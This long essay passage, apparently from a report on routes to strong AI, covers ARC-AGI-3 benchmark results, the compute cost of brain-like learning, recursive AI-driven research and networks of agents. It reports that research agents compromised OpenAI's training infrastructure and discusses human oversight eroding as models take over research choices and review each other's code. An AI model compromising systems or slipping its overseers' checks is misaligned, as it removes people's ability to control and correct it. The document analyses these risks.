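OpenAI had found out in July how much the harness mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with two settings that gave it the same kinds of memory as the Provider Adapter. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

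The same holds for Astra, which still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort under the Standard conditions. Memory evidently mattered more than long deliberation. But memory software can't explain the whole improvement, because Sol had scored just 7.8% under the same Standard conditions.

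Astra's method matters more for LeCun's argument than the size of its win. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic model. Its notes recorded where the objects were, which rules governed them and which moves should follow, in a shorthand it invented as it played. When the testers also let it run code, it wrote its own tools. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program to find paths, added the rules of combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened. A network trained largely on text had built a world model of sorts, and in the process had done something close to Chollet's program search.

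Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and with the Provider Adapter, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who completed it. Before the launch, the foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines. The result was strong evidence that LLMs could explore an unfamiliar world by means other than brute force.

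LeCun has not changed his. On 16 September, 13 days after Astra's release, he told an audience in Paris that LLMs are very limited and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Sceptics have several replies to the result:

- **Preparation.** The count of actions starts with the first move and leaves out everything the model practised beforehand. If Astra had trained on thousands of similar games, Chollet's objection about bought performance would apply to his own benchmark.
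- **Simplicity.** The games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A kitchen is neither, and LeCun's case concerns places more like kitchens.
- **Duration.** Astra remembers what it learned for as long as the software keeps the record. Its parameters are the same after the game as before, so Silver and Sutton's year-long stream of experience remains untested.

The last of these seems the strongest. The first would need evidence about Astra's training, and the second would have applied just as well in March, when critics could cite the low scores. The remaining sceptical case is now about work that takes months rather than puzzles that take an hour. Byrnes, for example, would expect AGI to write a business plan, found the company and bring it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, and he predicts that LLMs will never do so. Benchmark scores are weak evidence for or against that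 prediction.

### What a brain's worth of learning would cost

ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a human brain uses for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at electricity prices. Astra's cheapest run through the test set cost $17,332. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second covers many games and OpenAI's prices include much more than power. Still, brains show that general learning is possible on about 20 watts, which is a reason to estimate how much computation a brain's learning might take.

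A common estimate starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each passes on roughly one signal a second, and each signal counts as one or a few arithmetic operations, the brain does about 10^15 operations a second. A person of 32 has lived for about 10^9 seconds. Multiplying the two gives about 10^24 operations for a lifetime of learning.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the learning would take 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, it would cost $2.1 million, which a university department or a moderately rich individual could pay.

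With 100,000 such chips, the same calculation would take about seven hours. Astra's site has more chips than that, and probably faster ones. OpenAI hasn't said how long Astra trained, but training for three months on 100,000 H100s would take about 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly 300 times the lifetime estimate.

The speed of the brain is the least certain number. In a 2020 report on the question, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treated values from 10^13 to 10^17 as plausible and thought 10^15 more likely than not to be enough. The cost varies in proportion:

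| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 10^9 seconds | H100 hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 6,900 | $21,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 694,000 | $2.1 million |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 69 million | $208 million |

A student could pay for the run in the top row, while the one in the bottom row would require a well-funded company, though not necessarily one of the largest.

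How long the learning takes is a smaller worry, since most people can do adult work long before they turn 32. But a child's experience arrives in order and in real time. To fit 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, into a month, a developer would have to run a simulated world at about 380 times normal speed, or let hundreds of copies learn in parallel and then merge what they had learned. It would be easy to supply text at that rate, but hard to supply experience with real kitchens and customers.

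The estimate also treats a newborn brain as a blank network. Evolution shaped the brain's wiring and drives over hundreds of millions of years, and a builder would have to discover an equivalent. Byrnes would answer that the genome is too small to hold much detail. The genome's size limits how long the recipe can be, but a short recipe can still be very hard to find.

The most doubtful assumption is that anyone knows what to run. By 2022 DeepMind had already used more than half of the lifetime estimate to train a single model, Chinchilla (5.9 × 10^23 operations by the rule of 6 × N × D), which is clearly not strong AI. The price of the final run is therefore a lower limit on the cost of the project, because it leaves out the search for the method, which has already taken decades and, by Byrnes's account, billions of dollars.

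Byrnes himself guesses much lower. He thinks something like one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level system at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He expects training it to adult ability to take perhaps a couple of weeks. But a system learning at human speed on one card would need about twenty years. Training it in two weeks would take about 500 cards, or an algorithm that learns much faster than a child. A small group could still afford 500 cards.

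### Could the finders stay ahead?

If the final training run is cheap enough for a small group, others who learn the method can afford it too. Byrnes expects that once people know the method and have developed it, tens of thousands of actors worldwide will be able to train a superintelligence. Any advantage for the group that found the method would therefore depend on secrecy or a head start.

AI researchers have usually published their ideas. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, notes that researchers like to work where they can publish, because it builds their reputations, and that ideas also spread through staff and interns. He thinks the originator still keeps an advantage for a while after publication, because copying an idea and putting it to use takes time and effort. Even a brief period of exclusive knowledge could be worth a lot to someone who trades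 on it. But the originator can also fail to use its advantage. Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design behind present LLMs, in 2017, and OpenAI turned it into ChatGPT five years later.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also help a small group. If the new method is an addition to an LLM, the group can start from a network that someone else has already trained. How much this helps depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In late 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. By October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months, based on its capability index. Both figures are older than Astra, and a few months' lag matters more when models improve quickly. Still, a group with a really new idea can probably tolerate a starting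 point several months old. If the method starts from random parameters, as Byrnes expects, the lag hardly matters, except that the researchers would have a slightly worse coding assistant.

Experiments are a bigger handicap for a small group. New methods fail for many mundane reasons, and finding the cause may take many runs. A group that rents 1,000 H100s could finish one lifetime-sized run in 29 days, while a firm with 100,000 could do about a hundred in the same time. AMI's $1.03 billion would pay for nearly 500 such runs if it spent nothing on salaries, so a new company with rich backers is in a much better position than three people with little money. A clever group would test its ideas on small models first, but that works only if the method shows some sign of success at small scale. Many abilities of LLMs were unimpressive until the models grew.

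Large firms could also copy the method quickly, as the blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the industry has now done. If someone invents a new method in 2030, any large laboratory willing to bet on it can immediately provide enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. He expects laboratories to ignore such methods while LLMs still improve with scale, and to try all the proposals they have as soon as that stops. If so, a small group would have its best chance while LLMs were still doing well, when it would also find it hardest to attract investors.

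Alexander thinks the invention could come fairly soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *a* years a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Because the rule uses no information about AI except the date of the last major advance, it is a reasonable response to the idea that a new method must be far away, but it shows little beyond that.

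The chance of a lead also depends on how much work separates the first impressive result from superintelligence. Byrnes guesses between zero and 30 person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for the elapsed time. He compares the process to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It takes a great deal of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond any human.

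Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects weaker versions of the method to come first, which would need far more compute and which developers would combine with LLMs. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster would have trained a system that automates big parts of AI research. He also reads the history of Go differently. Programs took many years to pass through the human range, and he estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If the same held for general intelligence, the $2.1 million run would instead cost about $60 million to $600 million.

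Another commenter supports Greenblatt by arguing that natural selection works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should have many parts that are useful on their own. A third objects that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until they add the last piece. Byrnes similarly replies that partial versions will exist but will do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so nobody will pay attention to them.

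Greenblatt's version better fits the history of machine learning, including that of LLMs, whose core ideas took years to develop even though he thinks they would fit in a 30-page guide. Byrnes's version remains possible because his method would be unlike anything in that history. In both versions a small group could make the discovery, but they differ on whether it would still be ahead a year later. In Greenblatt's version it probably would not be, unless it sold itself to a company with a large cluster.

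### Who would choose, and who would notice

On the scaling route, somebody has to approve spending billions before a model exists. But a few researchers could decide to look for a new method with only an ordinary research grant or an investment in a start-up with no product. Whoever approved the funding might have no idea that it could lead to strong AI. Training could then be cheap enough for a single engineer to decide to do it and pay by credit card.

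Researchers who find a working method must also decide whether to publish it. Posting it online lets thousands of others train the system, and the researchers can't withdraw it afterwards. Byrnes observes that many people who work on alternatives to LLMs present their research as a safer kind of AI, saying it will lead to systems that are easier to control or interpret. He considers them sincere but mistaken. Public campaigns against AI also concentrate on LLMs, and may win these researchers some sympathy.

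Outsiders would have little evidence of such a project, because it might have no chip orders, power contracts or widely discussed product, the usual signs of frontier work. Byrnes expects no release before superintelligence and perhaps hardly any internal use. With such cheap training, the group would not need revenue, and its engineers would always be more useful improving the model than preparing it for customers. A government that knew the location of every large data centre would learn only a little about the project. The early versions would also look worse than an LLM at nearly everything, so even an inspector who visited the group might see no reason to return.

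If Greenblatt is right, the new method's development would be more visible. The weaker versions would need big clusters, whose owners would have investors to satisfy and would probably use the method in products alongside LLMs. Large firms would then make most of the later decisions, even if a small group had made the discovery.

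## AI systems that carry out AI research

Enlarging a model and looking for a new method are both intellectual work, so a good enough AI system could do them too. Its findings would go into a better system, which could then do the next round of research. This route, called recursive improvement, could speed itself up because the systems it produces also do the research.

### The argument and its missing step

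The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this idea in his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

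The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" to mean a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" to mean one above human level, and "AI++" to mean one at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

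Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The second assumes that people will reach AI by a method they can extend, for instance by improving a program. The third depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10% better than its designers and can design one that is 10% better than itself. If this continues, 49 generations bring a hundredfold improvement. If each gain is only half the last one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines never become more than about 21% better than the original designers.

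Good left this step out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects that his intelligence explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something else slows the cycle of self-improvement. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, meaning that people, or the machines themselves, might not want to continue.

The term "recursive self-improvement" can be confusing because some people use it for any help that AI gives to AI research, while others reserve it for a loop that runs without people (METR, 2026). AI has helped with AI research for years, so the useful question is how strong the feedback is.

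### One turn of the loop

Each research cycle starts with a problem, such as how to make training cheaper. An AI agent proposes changes, writes the code and tests it on small models, which take hours to train instead of months. Most of the changes fail. The team combines the successful ones, checks that they still help at a larger scale, and uses them to train the next big model. The team then uses that model as the agent for the next cycle.

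Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

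OpenAI has reported using AI in the second half of the research process, which turns findings into a model. It said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's safety does not mention this.

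Anthropic also gives every new model the same test, which gives an idea of how much each generation adds. The model receives code that trains a small network and has to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

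Better code is only one way for a system to improve its successors. Genewein and colleagues compare this kind of improvement to genetic evolution, and also include network designs, training procedures and chips in it. It may matter much more for AI than genetic evolution did for early humans, because code can change in an afternoon.

Improvement through data has been compared to culture. A model uses a lot of computation to produce a proof, a program or a worked answer, and later models can train on the result or look it up. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way, without any change to its underlying program. Its search found better moves than its network would have chosen alone, and training on those moves improved the network, which made the next search better.

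The third mechanism is division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. Specialists save resources, which a group can then use to support more specialists. Today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, because their "specialists" are often copies of one model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether specialisation will ever matter much for AI.

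### When each round takes less time than the last

Better AI supplies more research effort, but each further improvement also needs more effort, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. A simple model shows which of these effects wins. Let S be the quality of the software, for example the amount of useful work it gets from a fixed set of chips, and let E be all the research effort so far:

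S = E^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, so that new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S. Then:

- Doubling S requires E to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
- Since S has doubled, the effort arrives twice as fast.
- Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

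If r = 1.4, the factor is 0.82 and the doublings speed up. If r = 0.7, it is 1.35 and they slow down. At r = 1 they all take equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the first doubling takes a year, the rest go like this:

| | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5.4 months | 12 months | 3.3 years |
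| Tenth doubling | 2 months | 12 months | 14.5 years |
| All ten (a factor of 1,024) | 4.8 years | 10 years | 53 years |

With r = 1.4, the formula reaches infinite quality after 5.6 years, because the doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. Nothing physical grows to infinity, and they expect the curve to flatten into an S-shape at some point, but nobody knows where. Even with r = 0.7, AI would be improving after fifty years, though more and more slowly.

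Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works if both have been fairly steady. Results for older kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, while work on image recognition gave about 1.4. In a 2025 report on how large a software explosion could be, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

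For language models, Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Staff numbers and the compute for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the border. They also mention other estimates, from 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the largest scale to 10 times for all of development. With the same growth in effort, those would put r at 0.83 and 2.1. The available data are therefore consistent with either column of the table, or with something well beyond it.

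### Experiments, chips and evaluation

The formula holds only if AI systems do all the research and nothing else runs short. Computer engineers have a rule called Amdahl's law for the more usual case, in which a new tool speeds up only part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that the tool affects, and s is how many times faster the tool makes that part of the work. If AI makes 80% of a research project ten times faster, the whole project goes 3.6 times faster. If the 80% took no time at all, the project would go only 5 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already met this limit, because Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the constraint.

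The compute needed for experiments may limit progress more than review does. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Even a million AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips. They could partly compensate by choosing better experiments, but attempts to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra compute have been inconclusive. There is also evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly large models. If so, small experiments would miss some of the best ideas.

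Chip factories and power stations limit this route, as they limit scaling. There is also a slower feedback loop, in which better models earn more revenue and the developer spends it on more chips. This may help to sustain growth when better algorithms alone would not, but that growth would depend on how fast factories and power stations can be built.

Like reinforcement learning, the loop works best where a computer can score the result, but no such score exists for general intelligence beyond the level of the human evaluators. Genewein and colleagues warn that without a good score the process may stall or even make the systems worse. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up some parts of AI development much more than others, producing growth spurts. For example, if two training processes each use half the compute and AI makes one of them need almost none, the total falls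 by about half. The gains then stop until something improves the other process.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. METR has tried to estimate the cost of such easy improvements using NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 steps, the contestants had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that each 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that did not work, and that METR valued this time at roughly $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4%. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. The agents made only small contributions. This suggests that people had already found much of what was easy to improve, but it is weaker evidence about younger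 parts of the field, where people have spent less time looking.

### How much of the research AI does already

Most figures on AI's role in AI research come from the companies that sell the models. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged in May 2026, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects that the true effect was somewhat smaller. Self-estimates can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

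Anthropic tested models' judgement rather than their output, using 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which also had the outcome of the session, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64% itself, which does not mean that the model has better judgement than the staff, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had erred.

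In September Anthropic published a broader measure in a post about the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure is too high if they overrate Claude's work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose that if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any scenario that assumes strong AI is far off. A straight line through Anthropic's two figures would cross 50% in early 2027, though "leading" research and "substantially automating" it may be different things.

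OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, and the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computation a day at public prices. These figures measure how much work researchers hand over, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that they don't show how many researchers the agents could replace. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the daily spending had jumped from about $150 in late July, and guessed that this was when staff got access to Astra, a new model. If he is right, Astra changed how OpenAI did research within weeks, before the public could use it.

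OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often the agents succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once.

Naam draws the opposite conclusion in a September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though the use of agents has grown enormously. Researchers may be handing over harder work as the agents get better, which would hold the success rate down. In any case, spending on agents is only an input, and nobody outside the company can see how much faster the research itself has become.

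Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton, tested an AI agent on research that has no score to optimize. They took the central questions of two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for GPUs. Members of the human teams then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

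The agents managed all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the colleagues the team had asked for predictions. But the agents lacked judgement. They started with hypotheses much like the human authors' own, tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, and abandoned them. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The agents' AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions with different software.

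Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and both models are older than Astra. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on such open-ended questions. Anthropic argues that it depends on them rather little, because ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents that can't write a good conference paper might still be able to do most of that work.

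Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these figures to ask whether the loop can already accelerate without more people or chips. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points at least double the effective research effort, a gain of about 15% per point. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025, when its help with research was close to zero, and Opus 4.8. Taken at face value, the staff's fourfold estimate implies a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the required 15%.

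The feedback therefore appears too weak at present, and the fourfold estimate is probably too high anyway. But the 15% threshold depends on r. If r were 2.1, the highest of the three values for language models, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already have passed it. The gain per point also seems to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of the economists, who work at METR, wrote in its note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress, which may be what METR found when it reviewed Anthropic.

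### Gradual or sudden arrival

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how fast self-improving AI would advance in a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that a single project might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours, because an AI that rewrites its own program gets better at making further improvements. He cited human evolution, in which a modest change to the brains of our ape ancestors had enormous results. Hanson replied that innovation mostly consists of many small ideas, which firms copy, buy and sell, so one project would struggle to outgrow the rest of the world. He also expected growth to speed up suddenly, but across the whole economy. World output had doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry, and he argued that another change of that size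 would make it double within weeks or months.

Language models have developed more as Hanson described, through many small improvements at several firms that stay within months of one another. But the best systems now do AI research inside the firms that built them, sometimes before anyone else has access. If this feedback loop strengthened, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now, and the gains would have less time to spread through the market in ideas that Hanson described.

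In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called the arrival of strong AI slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a slow arrival would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Christiano thought a slow arrival was more likely than a fast one, because a slightly worse AI should come before a very powerful one and should already be worth a great deal of money.

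The test measures output, though, and the loop could run for a long time without affecting output much. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms and at other easily checked work, such as mathematics, while the rest of the economy changes little. If a later discovery turned this into general ability, output could double in one year without first doubling over four. The change would seem sudden to everyone except people inside the company, who would have seen it coming.

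The research group AI Impacts looked for precedents in several dozen historical technology trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of earlier progress at once. The most extreme was the first nuclear weapons, which increased explosive power per kilogram by the equivalent of several thousand years of progress at the previous rate. Others came mainly from building on a larger scale, such as the Great Eastern, an 1858 steamship that was far bigger than any before it and lost money. Large jumps are therefore rare, and while some followed from new physics, others happened because somebody decided to pay for something much larger than anyone had wanted before. Recursive improvement doesn't closely resemble either group, since it consists of many steps.

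The formula for the loop gives no sudden jump even when r is 1.4. The second doubling takes 82% as long as the first, a difference an outsider could easily put down to luck. How abrupt the change would feel depends mostly on how long the first doubling takes once AI does all the research. If it takes a year, the formula reaches infinity after more than five years. If it takes a month, the formula reaches infinity in less than six months, and few institutions could react in that time.

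### Where people still choose

People currently make at least five kinds of choice in each cycle of the loop. They pick the problem, allocate the compute, decide which results to believe, approve the training of the next model, and put that model to work. OpenAI classified what its agents wrote and found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of it in August, although every category of work had grown. Some people have proposed a delay before a new model may help build its successor, which would set a fixed date for the decision to put the model to work.

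Amdahl's law also explains why these choices are under pressure. When AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster, the fifth that people still do grows to 71% of the total time, and automating it becomes the obvious next improvement. This can happen with code review. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can be merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That is a sensible reason to use it, but it also means that one Claude checks code another has written.

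The choice of research direction could also pass to the model without anyone deciding to give it up. Staff might begin by following the model's suggestions when they have no strong view. If those suggestions usually turn out better than their own, overruling them starts to look wasteful, and a manager may start approving a month's budget instead of individual experiments. A person would still sign off on the work but would no longer have independent grounds for refusing. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were far from earning this much trust, because they could not tell when to abandon a bad idea.

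The remaining choices are easier to see for some kinds of improvement than for others. New training code takes effect when somebody starts a training run, which is expensive and has a definite start date. Notes, tools and worked solutions can help other agents the same day they are produced. If AI systems improved each other mainly through this kind of material, they could go through many rounds of improvement between one formal approval and the next.

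People can still stop these systems. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that training depended on after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But a later restriction held back only one model. On 7 August, OpenAI limited work on Astra to more secure environments, and within a week the number of GPUs doing reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Researchers moved other models onto the freed GPUs, which offset about 85% of the decline.

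## General ability arising from many connected AI systems

General ability might appear in a network of AI systems that different people built for different jobs, though no system in it is general by itself. Strong AI would then exist without anyone having set out to build it. Even when AI systems do the research, someone still starts a training run that produces a particular model.

### From a waking network to a market of agents

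*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) classed the network that "wakes up" as intelligence amplification rather than AI, because its millions of human users would supply much of the intelligence. Vinge thought amplification might be easier than building a mind from scratch, since the human brain already solves the hardest problems. He also expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved.

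Bostrom discussed this route in *Superintelligence* under the heading of networks and organisations. Better communication and institutions can make a group more capable without making any member cleverer, and he called the extreme case collective superintelligence. He doubted that machine intelligence would arise on the internet by luck when engineers struggle to build it on purpose. He found it more plausible that many people would spend years improving search, data formats, software agents and the protocols between them, until these could support a more unified intelligence.

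In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, describes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of AI systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. One of the services is developing new ones, so the collection could grow until it covered nearly everything people want done. Nobody would need a single agent with broad goals of its own. LLMs only partly fit this picture, since one model can now translate a document, write a program and draft a contract.

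In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that the first AGI may be a network of agents running on such models, each below AGI level, whose complementary skills add up to general ability. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. On this view, AGI would be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people would mostly direct and check the work.

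### How the pieces would fit together

The hypothesis depends on agents being good at different things. Many of today's agents run on the same few models, but their developers add different scaffolding, the instructions, tools and control software that turn a model into an agent. Scaffolding for legal work can make an agent better at legal work and worse at other jobs. Price also encourages specialisation, because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough.

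Specialized AI agents can help one another only if they can find each other and exchange work. Two shared standards already help with this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets them describe their skills and hand over tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

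Their example is a financial report that no single agent in the group can produce:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides it up.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
4. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

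The group can do financial analysis that no member can do alone, mostly because each member lacks tools that the others have. A developer could give all of those tools to one agent, and many agents in 2026 can already search, read documents and run code. The example would be more convincing if the members had things that are harder to copy, such as a hospital's records, permission to move money, or a laboratory robot.

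An orchestrator isn't strictly necessary. In a market, an agent that lacks a skill could buy it from another agent, and prices would direct work to whoever did it most cheaply. An agent gains from hiring a specialist when

specialist's price + cost of the exchange < cost of doing the task itself

Suppose a general agent could do a job for $5 and a specialist could do it for $1. If finding the specialist, agreeing on terms and connecting the two systems costs $6, the general agent does the job itself. If those steps cost ten cents, it hires the specialist, which may in turn hire a narrower one. As these costs fall, agents therefore form more connections, even if none of them becomes more capable.

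Tomašev and colleagues expect these costs to determine how quickly general ability emerges. Electricity and computers took a long time to raise productivity because firms first had to reorganise around them, and agents may be slow to do so for the same reason. But if standards cut the cost of connecting agents to almost nothing, the network could become dense very quickly. A better orchestrator could also cause a sudden jump in ability by making good use of skills the network already had.

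A network that worked together for long enough might become what philosophers call a group agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a corporation can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. For example, a committee of three might agree to buy a firm only if it is both sound and cheap. One member thinks it is both, another thinks it is only sound, and the third thinks it is only cheap. If the committee votes on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one and it buys the firm, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. In the same way, a network could surprise a developer who had tested every agent in it.

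### Signs that the threshold has passed

A company can run a set of tests on a new model before it releases it. Nobody releases a patchwork, and it may have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues would say that one had emerged when a network routinely solved tasks that none of its members could solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects to count as general intelligence. They suggest watching for:

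- growth in the difficulty of the tasks that the best groups of agents can complete;
- a rising rate at which new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability;
- stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information and last beyond any one job.

The financial report already meets the requirement for a single task, so whether a network has general ability depends on the range of tasks it can do. That range is hard to measure from outside, because an observer would have to know what the network had done, how much of it any one agent could have done, and whether people had helped. The best single agents also change every few months, so a task that only a network could do in March may be routine for one model by September.

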